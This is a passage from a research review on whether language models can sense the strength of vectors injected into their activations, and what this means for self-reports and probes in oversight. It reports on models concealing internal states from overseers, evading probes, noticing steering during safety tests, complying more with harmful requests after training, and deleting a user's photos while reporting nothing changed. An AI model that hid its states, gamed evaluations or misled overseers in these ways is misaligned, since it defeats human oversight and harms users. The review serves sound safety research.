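For pressure on the skin, a was about 0.3 and b about 1.3, which gives a slope of 0.9, close to Weber's law. For electrical stimulation, a was about 2.6 and b about 0.9, which gives a slope of −0.4. The formula is not in the paper and holds only for small differences. It also predicts that the threshold for electrical stimulation falls as strength increases, whereas the monkeys' thresholds stayed nearly constant. Still, it shows how a steeply rising response can keep the threshold from growing in proportion to strength.

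Kim and colleagues say only that these differences might explain why Weber's law fails. The exponents for electrical stimulation come from a simulation fitted to behaviour, so they aren't independent evidence of what the neurons did. The simulation also leaves out connections between neurons.

The evidence from people is mixed. Greenspon, Shelchkova and colleagues (2024), in *Intracortical microstimulation of human somatosensory cortex induces natural perceptual biases*, write that sensations from intracortical microstimulation seem to follow Weber's law, but that not all studies find this. Their experiment, with three people who had spinal cord injuries, can't show how the threshold changes with strength because it compared other currents with a single standard of 60 microamps.

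*Sensory restoration by epidural stimulation of the lateral spinal cord* reports a clearer result. In four amputees, difference thresholds grew in proportion to the current, as Weber's law predicts, but perceived intensity grew linearly with the current. A linear response whose noise grows in proportion to it would explain both findings, while Fechner's logarithmic scale would not. Thresholds alone can't distinguish the two explanations, so an experimenter who found a slope of 1 for injected vectors would also want to measure how the model's internal response grows with strength.

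The brain experiments show that one observer can follow Weber's law for natural stimuli but not for artificial ones. A language model could similarly have a Weber fraction of 0.2 for written numbers and a constant threshold for injected vectors. The experiments don't predict which slope a transformer will have, because the explanation for their results depends on how neurons fire.

The law can also depend on how an experimenter makes the stimulus stronger. *Detection and discrimination of electrical stimuli* compared longer electrical pulses with stronger ones. The absolute thresholds were similar in charge per pulse, but the Weber fractions differed significantly. An experimenter can strengthen an injection by scaling up the vector or by adding the same vector to more tokens. Even if a model detects both at the same total strength, the experimenter would need to measure its difference thresholds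 separately for each method.

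## Whether the answers rest on introspection

Llama 3.1 8B can often tell which of two sentences has the stronger injection, at least when the injection comes early. It is tempting to conclude that the model notices how strong its own injected thoughts are. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The model's answers vary with injection strength.
2. The text gives no clue to the strength, so the answers depend on the activations.
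3. They depend on the activations because the network registers the strength, and not because the injection pushes the answer the right way by some other path.
4. The network registers the strength as a fact about its own state.

Accuracy above chance supports the first premise. Injection experiments secure the second because the experimenter changes only the activations, but some other tests of self-report do not secure it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined the neurofeedback task, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to label sentences according to its own activations. For some of the labels, simple classifiers did as well as the model using only the vectors that represent the words before any layer has processed them. For the labels based on morality, Singh and colleagues broke the link with meaning by shuffling the moral categories before computing the direction.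 The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common answer.

Most of the dispute over injection concerns the last two premises.

### A right answer by another path

Morris and Plunkett (2025) named the main objection "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An intervention that changes a model's internal state may also change its report separately, so the report can match the state without depending on it. For example, fine-tuning a model to take risks might also teach it to describe itself as a risk-taker. That description would be accurate even if the tendency played no part in producing it.

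Morris and Plunkett first thought that Lindsey's detection question avoided this problem. A vector for "all caps" has nothing to do with receiving an injection, so it seemed that it could produce a "yes" only through the altered state. The problem remains when the model is asked to name the concept, because the vector pushes the model towards the word.

Shiller replied in a comment on the post with a story about a playwright who can win $1,000 by working the word "aardvark" into a play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright has the patient say yes to set up a line about seeing an aardvark, although nobody has noticed any stimulation. A model with an injected concept might likewise say "yes" because this leads naturally to a sentence about the concept. Morris and Plunkett accepted the point and amended their post. Lindsey's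 alternative prompt, which lets the model talk about any concept after a "no", makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out subtler versions.

Unrelated factual questions may also be too easy a control, so *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* used absurd questions that resembled the injection prompt. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen3-235B reported 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it answered yes on 16.3 percent of coherent trials when asked about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than this at the same layer, but at many other layers it was just as likely to report that a *different* model had received an injection. Some of its detections were probably bypasses of this kind.

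*Introspection or entropy?*, an online post about 14 open models, proposes another path by which an injection could change the answer. It measured how far injections moved the gap between the logits for "YES" and "NO", both on the injection question and on factual questions whose answer is no. On average, the gap moved only 0.013 logits further on the injection question, with a 95 percent interval from −0.14 to +0.16. But results for individual models ranged from +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 in one with 32 billion. Because the models vary so much, a sample of 14 can estimate the average for models in general only to within about one logit either way, and the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

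The post's explanation is that injections make models less certain, which shrinks large gaps between the "yes" and "no" logits towards zero. Injections weaken a firm "no" to "Is the Earth flat?" and, in several models, a firm "yes" to "Is the Earth round?". Models normally answer the injection question with a firm "no", so a loss of certainty would look like detection.

None of these paths easily explains a correct comparison of two strengths. Both sentences contain the same concept, so answering "1" makes it no easier for the model to talk about bread than answering "2". The forced choice also removes any push towards "yes", even one that grows with strength, as *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports for small models. If injections make the model less certain, the effect cancels out when the experimenter tests each pair in both orders. Suppose a model prefers "1" by 0.8 logits without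 injections, and any pair of injections halves this to 0.4. The answer then shifts towards "2" in both orders, which is correct in only one of them, so the model scores 50 percent.

### Stronger, or just more noticeable

A more strongly injected sentence may simply stand out more, in which case the model would be reporting which sentence is more noticeable rather than comparing injection strengths. The attention measurements in *Detecting the Disturbance* make this plausible. The shift in attention identified the injected sentence on every trial in layer 3, just after the injection, on 67 to 97 percent of trials in layers 4 to 8, and on 37 percent in the last dozen layers, compared with 20 percent by chance. If a longer vector attracts more attention, more information from that sentence will reach the token where the model answers.

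The model might tend to choose the more prominent sentence whatever the question, even when asked which sentence was more cheerful. This would be a clear case of causal bypassing. Or it might use prominence as evidence only when the question is about injections. That case is harder to classify, because how much a sentence stands out inside the network is a fact about the network's state.

The easy questions that Fornasiere and colleagues used to find the usable range of noise also test for such a pull. A model that always chose the disturbed sentence would be right about half the time on unrelated questions, such as which sentence was about animals. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B answered more than 95 percent of these questions correctly at strengths where they could also locate the disturbance perfectly. For most of their eight models, the researchers also ruled out the possibility that the disturbed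 sentence merely seemed less probable as text.

As with the yes/no controls, this rules out a strong pull but not a moderate one. The questions are easy, so the model may give the right answers a much higher probability than the alternatives, and a moderate pull wouldn't change them. Questions with a smaller gap in probability would be a harder test.

### Changing the text instead

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish an injection from an unusual prompt. In their "gaslight" condition, they left the activations unchanged and told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Then they asked the usual question about injected thoughts.

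When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could choose only "injection" or "no injection", they rarely gave false alarms on ordinary trials and detected a fair share of real injections, much as Claude did. But they also often labelled the obsession prompts as injections. With a third option added for manipulation through the text, the models still did poorly. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

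The result with three options is the stronger evidence, since neither of the original two answers really fits an obsession prompt. But a model could fail because it has never learned which internal signs go with which cause. Someone with ringing ears can notice a sound without knowing whether it comes from the room. Singh and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They claim only that success in Lindsey's design doesn't demonstrate introspection, not that models lack it.

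For strength, the equivalent question is whether related text can make an injection seem stronger. If a sentence about a bakery raises the strength that the model reports for a "bread" injection, the model's answers reflect the total bread-related activation. Such answers might still be a good measure of the model's state, even though they would be a poor measure of the injection's strength.

### Detection without knowing the content

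Models often detect an injection and then name the wrong concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Qwen3-235B named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 percent of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. The guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant things, whatever concept was injected.

The timing of Qwen's answers also suggests that the model first registers that something is unusual, and arrives at the right word later because the vector is still pushing it toward that word. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while right ones appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35. When the injection stopped before the reply began, the detection rate hardly changed, but at layer 50 and beyond the model mentioned the right concept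 much less often.

*Introspection or entropy?* tested this more directly by asking about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting a very different one, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models was significantly more inclined to say yes when the injected concept matched the one in the question. The post takes this as evidence against introspection, on the grounds that a model that represented its own state would represent *which* thought it had. But some of these models showed no sign of detecting injections at all, so for them the lack of a difference between concepts is weak evidence about whether they introspect.

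A model could judge the strength of a change without knowing its content, just as a person can tell which hand holds more weight without knowing what is in either. But it would then be judging how disturbed its processing was, rather than how strongly it was thinking about a particular concept, such as bread.

### What happens inside as strength rises

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used transcoders to trace how Gemma3-27B detects injections. Transcoders are separately trained approximations of a model's MLPs that split the MLPs' computation into many simpler features. Features called "evidence carriers" are most common just after the injection layer, and each becomes more active as the injection grows along directions it responds to. Later features, called "gates", make the model more likely to answer "No". They are most active without an injection and become less active as the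 injected vector gets longer in either direction. For the most important gate, the correlation between activity and injection size was −0.85.

The evidence carriers act on the gates. Switching the carriers off at strength 4 roughly doubled the main gate's activity. Resetting the top gates to their values from a run without an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Removing the features that most favoured "Yes" had no measurable effect. Detection in this model therefore works mainly by suppressing a default "No".

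A simple push along one direction can't explain the detections. If it did, injecting a vector or its exact opposite could trigger detection, but not both. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection in both directions 23.3 percent of the time, compared with 3.2 percent for pairs it usually missed.

This is good evidence that the network computes a graded signal of disturbance, but weaker evidence that the signal is about the network's own state. Many of the gates are active around negative answers in ordinary text, so suppressing them might weaken "no" on all kinds of questions, which would produce the kind of lost certainty described in *Introspection or entropy?*. Measuring the gates while the model answers unrelated questions under the same injections would show whether this happens.

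The gates' values also can't fall below zero, so a model that relied on them to judge strength couldn't distinguish between injections strong enough to switch them off completely. And a single overall signal isn't enough to determine which of two sentences has the stronger injection, so the network has to keep a separate trace for each sentence and compare the two.

Zou and colleagues found attention heads that do something similar for location. In three models, one group of 32 heads affects whether the model reports any position, while one or two later heads help select which position. They took the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one position, and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the later heads' run on 38 to 40 percent of trials and the position from the first group's run on 3 to 5 percent. Repeating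 this with two different strengths at the same position would show whether these heads carry information about strength as well as location.

### Controls for a strength comparison

An experimenter can separate the main explanations by changing the question or the text while keeping the injections the same.

| Test | Prominence pulls the answer | The model reports what stands out | The model reports injection strength |
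|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which injection is *weaker* | Same sentence as before | The other sentence | The other sentence |
| Ask an unrelated question with a close answer | Stronger injection favoured | No effect | No effect |
| Make the weaker sentence stand out by changing its text | Altered sentence favoured | Altered sentence favoured | No effect |

Asking for the weaker injection costs almost nothing, because it changes one word of the prompt. The unrelated question takes more care. It should be one on which the model is normally undecided, such as which of two bland sentences is more cheerful. The effect of the injections on any question q can then be written as:

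L = b + k(α₁ − α₂)

L is the logit for "1" minus the logit for "2", b is the model's preference without injections, and k measures how much a difference in strength changes the answer. If k is 0.20 for the strength question and 0.15 for the cheerfulness question, three-quarters of the apparent sensitivity does not depend on what the experimenter asked. With the same noise, the remaining quarter alone would give a difference threshold four times as large.

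The changes to the text need to disturb the activations about as much as an injection does. An experimenter could put different clauses before a sentence and measure how far each one moves the activations of the sentence's tokens. This method can match only fairly weak injections, because two activations of equal length that point in unrelated directions differ by about 1.4 times that length. The strongest vectors in the Llama comparison were more than three times as long as a typical activation.

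In their location test, Zou and colleagues also replaced one of ten listed words with a concept word or a random one. The models named the replaced position at most 11 percent of the time, which suggests that they don't mistake an odd word for an injection. But the words in each list were already unrelated, so the replacement may not have stood out. A strange word in an ordinary sentence would be a fairer test.

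Tests with random vectors help to show what sort of signal the model uses, but the published results seem to conflict. Zou and colleagues argue that a general anomaly detector would respond to any large disturbance, but their models almost never located random vectors. In the test by Rubin and colleagues, OLMo 3 32B located random vectors 32.6 percent of the time and concept vectors 42.8 percent of the time when they were injected at layer 6.

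The answer format may explain part of the difference. Zou and colleagues allowed the answer "none", and Rubin and colleagues did not. In Zou and colleagues' trials with random vectors, Llama 3.1 8B named a position 24.9 percent of the time. It named the correct position in 6.7 percent of all trials, which is 27 percent of those where it named one, compared with the 10 percent expected if the vectors made no difference. The model apparently had some information about the vectors' positions but usually answered "none". Comparing two strengths doesn't allow that answer, so it may reveal more sensitivity to random vectors than a detection test does.

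To test whether the model has a common measure of strength, an experimenter could put a different concept in each of the two sentences, using concepts that don't appear in any training or example. A model that relies on something specific to one concept, such as how likely the word "bread" has become, should then do much worse. The experimenter would first have to check how strongly each concept registers on its own.

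### Whether ordinary machinery could be introspection

*Detecting the Disturbance* attributes Llama's success to general mechanisms that also process ordinary text, such as attention, rather than to specialised introspection circuits. If a model passes all of these tests using such mechanisms, whether its answers rest on introspection depends on the definition. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a proposal by Comsa and Shanahan that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the state to the report. A correct comparison of strengths would qualify, unless the definition also restricts what kind of causal process counts.

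Singh and colleagues use a stronger notion, which requires the network to represent something *about* its other representations. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeds some limit. The rule would be accurate and would depend on the activations, but it wouldn't monitor them in this stronger sense.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. They read Lindsey's fourth condition as excluding only a direct translation of the disturbance into an answer. Their models do something less direct, since resetting the first group of heads suppresses the report even when the later heads still carry the location. This shows that there is an intermediate stage, but a device that does not introspect, such as a burglar alarm with an off switch, can have one too.

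The comparison with people doesn't settle whether the answers rest on introspection either. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* likens its results to Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) account, in which people notice that something is happening in their minds and then invent an explanation. The paper treats the noticing as real introspection. Singh and colleagues cite the same psychologists to warn that apparent self-knowledge can come from guesswork and shallow cues.

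One proposed test of introspection is to look for a monitoring process that can fail separately from the processing it monitors. The Gemma experiment is a first step. Resetting the gates removed about three-quarters of the detections, but when the model was made to guess the concept, its success rate fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. To apply this test to strength, researchers would need to find a component whose removal ruins judgements of injection strength but leaves other comparisons between the same sentences intact.

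A difference threshold measures how much information about a change's strength reaches the model's answer, by whatever route. It can't show whether the answer rests on introspection, since even a kitchen scale can have a tiny threshold. A high threshold also doesn't prove that a state is absent. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, models almost never reported a pain state, but it still changed their behaviour, and they could learn to name it without error.

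## What thresholds would mean for using self-reports in oversight

An overseer may not care whether a model's answers are introspective, as long as they reliably warn of problems inside the model. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* raises the possibility that a model could monitor itself and flag unusual internal states, deceptive reasoning or misaligned goals before they cause harm. It also warns that reports with no real connection to those states would give false assurance.

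The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Many monitors read an agent's actions and written reasoning, so they can miss an internal state that shows up in neither. A self-monitor could be as simple as software that copies each conversation, adds a question about the model's internal state, and alerts a person if the model answers yes.

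### How strong a fault has to be

Suppose a tendency to deceive the user corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and the strength along that direction is 3 in a conversation that goes wrong. If the strength is near zero in harmless conversations, the self-monitor works when its absolute threshold is below 3. If it is often 2 in harmless conversations, perhaps because they discuss lying, the difference threshold at a pedestal of 2 matters instead. A model that needs a difference of 2 would miss the deceptive tendency, even if it could detect a strength of 1 against a background of zero.

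These numbers are invented because the experiments measure thresholds for injected vectors, not the strength of real faults. A threshold alone can't show whether a self-monitor would catch real faults.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Qwen 2.5 32B, the best detector in *Steering Awareness*, reported 95.5 percent of injections and gave no false alarms in 125 clean trials. Its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4 percent, because a model with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of giving no false alarms in 125 independent trials.

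Now suppose that one conversation in 10,000 has the fault. Among a million conversations, 100 have it, and the model reports the fault in about 96 of them. At a false alarm rate of 2.4 percent, it also reports the fault in about 24,000 of the other 999,900, so only about 0.4 percent of its reports are correct.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are right | Clean trials needed to show the rate is this low |
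|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 24,000 | 0.4% | 125 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% | 300,000 |

The last column gives the number of independent trials, all without a false alarm, needed to establish the rate with 95 percent confidence. The detector's false-alarm rate may be as low as the one in the bottom row, but 125 trials are too few to establish that.

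A stricter criterion would reduce false alarms but raise the absolute threshold. If the evidence follows a bell curve, the criterion is 2.0 standard deviations above the clean average for a false alarm rate of 2.4 percent, and 3.7 for a rate of 0.01 percent. If d′ is also proportional to strength, a state has to be 1.9 times as strong at the lower false alarm rate for the model to report it half the time.

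Even in the top row, an alarm raises the chance of a fault from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 250. An overseer could pass the 24,000 flagged conversations to a second, more expensive check. If that check had the same hit and false alarm rates and made independent errors, 14 percent of the conversations flagged by both checks would have the fault. Asking the same model again probably wouldn't be an independent check, since whatever caused the first false alarm would still be in the conversation.

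### Comparing a report with a probe

Overseers with access to the activations can train a probe instead of asking the model. Observer efficiency measures how much of the available signal the model's report captures. It is the squared ratio of the report's d′ to the d′ of the best possible reader. A reader's d′ grows with √n when it combines n independent, equally informative readings, so a model with 25 percent efficiency does as well as the best reader would with a quarter of the readings.

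Efficiency can also be calculated from thresholds if d′ is proportional to strength. In that case d′ = kα, where α is the strength and k is the sensitivity per unit of strength. The strength needed to reach any fixed d′ is d′/k, so an observer with half the sensitivity needs twice the strength. If a model's threshold for self-report is twice that of a probe, its efficiency relative to the probe is (1/2)², or 25 percent. Its efficiency relative to the best possible reader may be lower, because the probe isn't necessarily that reader.

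In published comparisons, reports range from fairly efficient to useless. When OLMo 3 32B had to say which of nine sentences contained an injection, its efficiency was at most about one half. Ferrara compared yes-or-no reports with probes on the same activations in two 7-billion-parameter models. The probes were right 75 percent of the time in one model and 95.8 percent in the other, and a probe trained on the last layer before the answer made no errors on held-out data. The reports were no more accurate than chance. At the upper limit of Ferrara's estimate, their d′ was about 0.005, compared with 1.35 for the weaker probe, so their efficiency was less than 0.002 percent.

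*All Quiet on the Neural Front* found a similar gap for pain. It injected a direction associated with pain while Llama and Qwen models worked on ordinary tasks, then asked them what had changed. Probes distinguished pain from sadness at least 98 percent of the time, but under most combinations of model, wording and strength, the models named pain in none of 120 trials. The reasoning used for the 125 clean trials puts the true rate below 2.5 percent.

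A graded measure can also reveal information that a yes-or-no answer hides, as Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence did in Ferrara's experiment. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read a model's choice among nine injected concepts from one of its last layers. The choices carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about which concept was injected, and they were most informative under a prompt for which the yes-or-no answers were at chance. An overseer who can see the logits or late-layer activations should use those instead of the printed answer.

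### When a report could still add something

A model computes its report from its activations, so a perfect readout of all of them would make the report redundant. But real probes usually read one layer at one token and detect only what they were built to detect. The report could draw on more of the computation.

Failed recall is a natural example. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared ways of predicting when six language models would fail to produce an answer. The probability a model assigned to its own answer being correct and the variation among 20 sampled answers both predicted failure better than a probe on the model's activations. The models' verbal reports didn't reflect the failures well. The average failure rate of the other five models on the same question also predicted failure better than every probe, so the probes may have detected how hard a question was rather than anything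 particular to one model.

If a report and a probe make independent errors, the square of their combined d′ is the sum of the squares of their individual d′ values. Adding a report with 25 percent efficiency relative to the probe would then raise d′ by 12 percent. If both make errors on the same conversations, the gain is smaller and may be zero.

Reports might help more where no probe exists. A user who reaches a model only through a chat window can't read its activations, and nobody can train a probe for a fault they haven't thought of. An open question such as "Is anything unusual?" might in principle cover such faults. However, in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, models trained to name certain injected states did so perfectly on new tasks but correctly named states they hadn't been trained on at most 6 percent of the time. They mostly reported nothing or gave the label of a similar state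 from their training. Such a reporter needs much the same labelled examples as a probe and identifies little beyond them.

### From injected vectors to natural states

The size of a raw concept vector is a rough guide to how strong a natural state might be, because the vector moves the activations about as far as its topic normally does. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at two to four times this size, and even then it usually failed. The trained Gemma 2 9B detected half of injections at about 0.9 times this size and none at 0.5 times. A model that is considering a lie while writing about something else may well represent lying more weakly than one asked to talk about lying. If so, even the trained model could miss it.

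Natural states can be strong. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, insults and threats addressed to the assistant raised activations along the pain direction by 4.1 to 9.7 standard deviations, depending on the model, compared with neutral requests. But anyone reading those conversations could see the insults. A self-monitor is most useful for states with no obvious cause in the text, and we don't know how strong those states are.

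An injection also enters at one layer or a band of layers, while a natural state can build up over many layers and tokens, which could make it easier to report. If 16 tokens each carried an independent trace with a d′ of 0.5, combining them would give a d′ of 2. But an injection doesn't fit the surrounding text, and a model that detects injections by that mismatch might miss a state that arises from the context.

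Training on injections could even teach a model not to report states it produced by itself. *Steering Awareness* trained the model to report nothing on clean examples, whatever its activations naturally contained. This suits a detector of outside interference, but a self-monitor has to report the model's own states.

The most direct evidence on natural states comes from Martorell and Bianchi, who compared ratings with probe scores in ordinary conversations. In the 13 of 32 combinations of model and state that had a significant positive association, the probe score before the question explained on average 2 percent of the variation in the rating, a correlation of about 0.14. If both measures follow a bell curve, an overseer who flagged the conversations with the highest 5 percent of ratings would catch about 9 percent of those with the highest 5 percent of probe scores, compared with 5 percent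 if the overseer picked the same number at random.

Over ten turns, the average ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the matching probe scores fell, so an overseer relying on the ratings would have got the direction of all three trends wrong. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, did no better. Errors in the probes could explain some of the mismatch, although adding the probe directions to the activations changed the models' replies as expected in every case. Asking for a rating also displaces the state being rated, and better probes would not fix that.

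When a state arises naturally, researchers rarely know the correct answer, so they can't simply count hits and false alarms. They could instead create the state by training the model or changing its situation, then check that it is present using both a probe and the model's behaviour before asking the model about it. The result would still depend on how closely the created state resembles a natural one.

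### Detection without resistance

Models can become less resistant to interference after they are trained to detect it. *Steering Awareness* tested five models on 150 factual questions from a set called PopQA, injecting vectors that pushed them towards particular wrong answers. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often after detection training. The increase ranged from 4 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B to 25 in Gemma 2 9B, which went from 14.1 to 39.6 percent.

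The researchers suggest that the signal behind the report doesn't cancel the injection's effect on the rest of the answer, and that the training also weakened the models' knowledge. Part of the increase in successful injections comes from the scoring. At the highest strength, 55 percent of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, and an incoherent answer can't count as the intended wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent, which gave the injections more chances to succeed. Scoring only the coherent answers would show how much of the increase remains.

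The training also weakened refusals. Without any injection, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1 percent of harmful requests before the training and 23 percent after it. Injecting a vector that promotes compliance raised these rates to as much as 19 and 55 percent, respectively. Roughly two-thirds of the gap between the two versions was therefore present without injection.

Gemma 2 9B's general ability fell the most. Detection training had changed the model through an adapter, a set of small weight changes that researchers can scale up or down.

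| Share of the adapter applied | Injections detected | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| 1 | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

A self-monitor isn't practical if the model loses most of its mathematical ability to gain it, but that loss doesn't seem inevitable. The Qwen models lost less. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, the smallest Llama model learned to locate injections much better and lost only 2.4 points on the same test of general knowledge. That study didn't test mathematics, where Gemma lost the most.

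Some models resist steering without being trained to detect it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic. In 3.8 percent of cases, Llama-3.3-70B stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Smaller models did this less often. Switching off 26 internal features linked to staying on topic cut the rate of repeated attempts to answer by a quarter. The researchers note that such resistance could protect a model from attackers but also interfere with steering that makes it safer.

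### Evaluations that steer the model

Some safety tests depend on models not noticing changes to their activations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so researchers sometimes suppress its internal representation of being tested. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this to check its measurements and found no increase in self-preservation in the models it could steer. This result is reassuring only if the models didn't react to the intervention itself. Ordinary users don't alter a model's activations, so a model that detected the change would have a new reason to conclude that it was in a test.

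Evaluators can use the absolute threshold to judge how strongly they can steer a model before detection becomes a risk. Steering below that threshold may have too little effect. The trained Gemma detected 94 percent of concept vectors at twice their raw length. But in the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B, a compliance vector scaled to four times the typical length of a concept vector raised compliance with harmful requests only from 1 to 2 percent. Evaluators could also steer in directions the model doesn't detect, since the trained Gemma missed nearly all vectors that pointed away from those in its training. This works only if the model hasn't learned to detect those directions too.

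Most models have had no detection training, and they usually deny any injection. But in a Qwen model without that training, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a signal for "yes" in the late layers that was suppressed in its answers. They conclude that safety methods shouldn't assume by default that models fail to notice changes to their activations. Such a signal may not affect behaviour, but evaluators could check by injecting an unrelated vector that is just as detectable. If that vector also improves the model's behaviour on the test, the model may be reacting to the intervention itself.

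### How far to rely on self-reports

Self-reports have become more worth developing because other ways of monitoring models are getting weaker. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the UK institute's pre-release tests, some faster than expected. These trends would make a report on a state that never appears in the written reasoning more valuable.

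Models may also have a practical advantage in reading their own activations. Several studies have trained models to describe activations in words and found that models explain their own activations better than other models can. Singh and colleagues argue that this follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection, because another model first has to learn an unfamiliar set of representations. Either way, an overseer could benefit by training a separate copy of the model to describe activations, which wouldn't require the model under suspicion to answer honestly.

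The main weakness of asking the model directly is that it may not answer honestly. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows, and that control could extend to self-reports, which the model also writes. Threshold experiments measure what a model can report when it has no reason to hide anything. A model concealing a state could answer "no" at any strength, however low its measured threshold. Probes don't depend on the model's willingness to answer, although *Steering Awareness* cites work in which models learned to evade probes too.

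A model can give false assurance without being dishonest. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs 80 percent of the time under the pain direction and 29 percent under the sadness direction. In the study's main experiment, all 17,640 reports stated that nothing had changed. Ferrara concludes that overseers need to check a model's self-reports against an internal reference before relying on them.

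The higher a self-monitor's hit rate, the more a "no" lowers the chance of a fault. If one conversation in 10,000 has a fault and the monitor catches 95.5 percent of faults, a "no" lowers the chance to about 1 in 217,000. With the 20 percent hit rate of the best Claude models in Lindsey's study, a "no" lowers it only to 1 in 12,500. If a model never reports the fault, the chance stays at 1 in 10,000.
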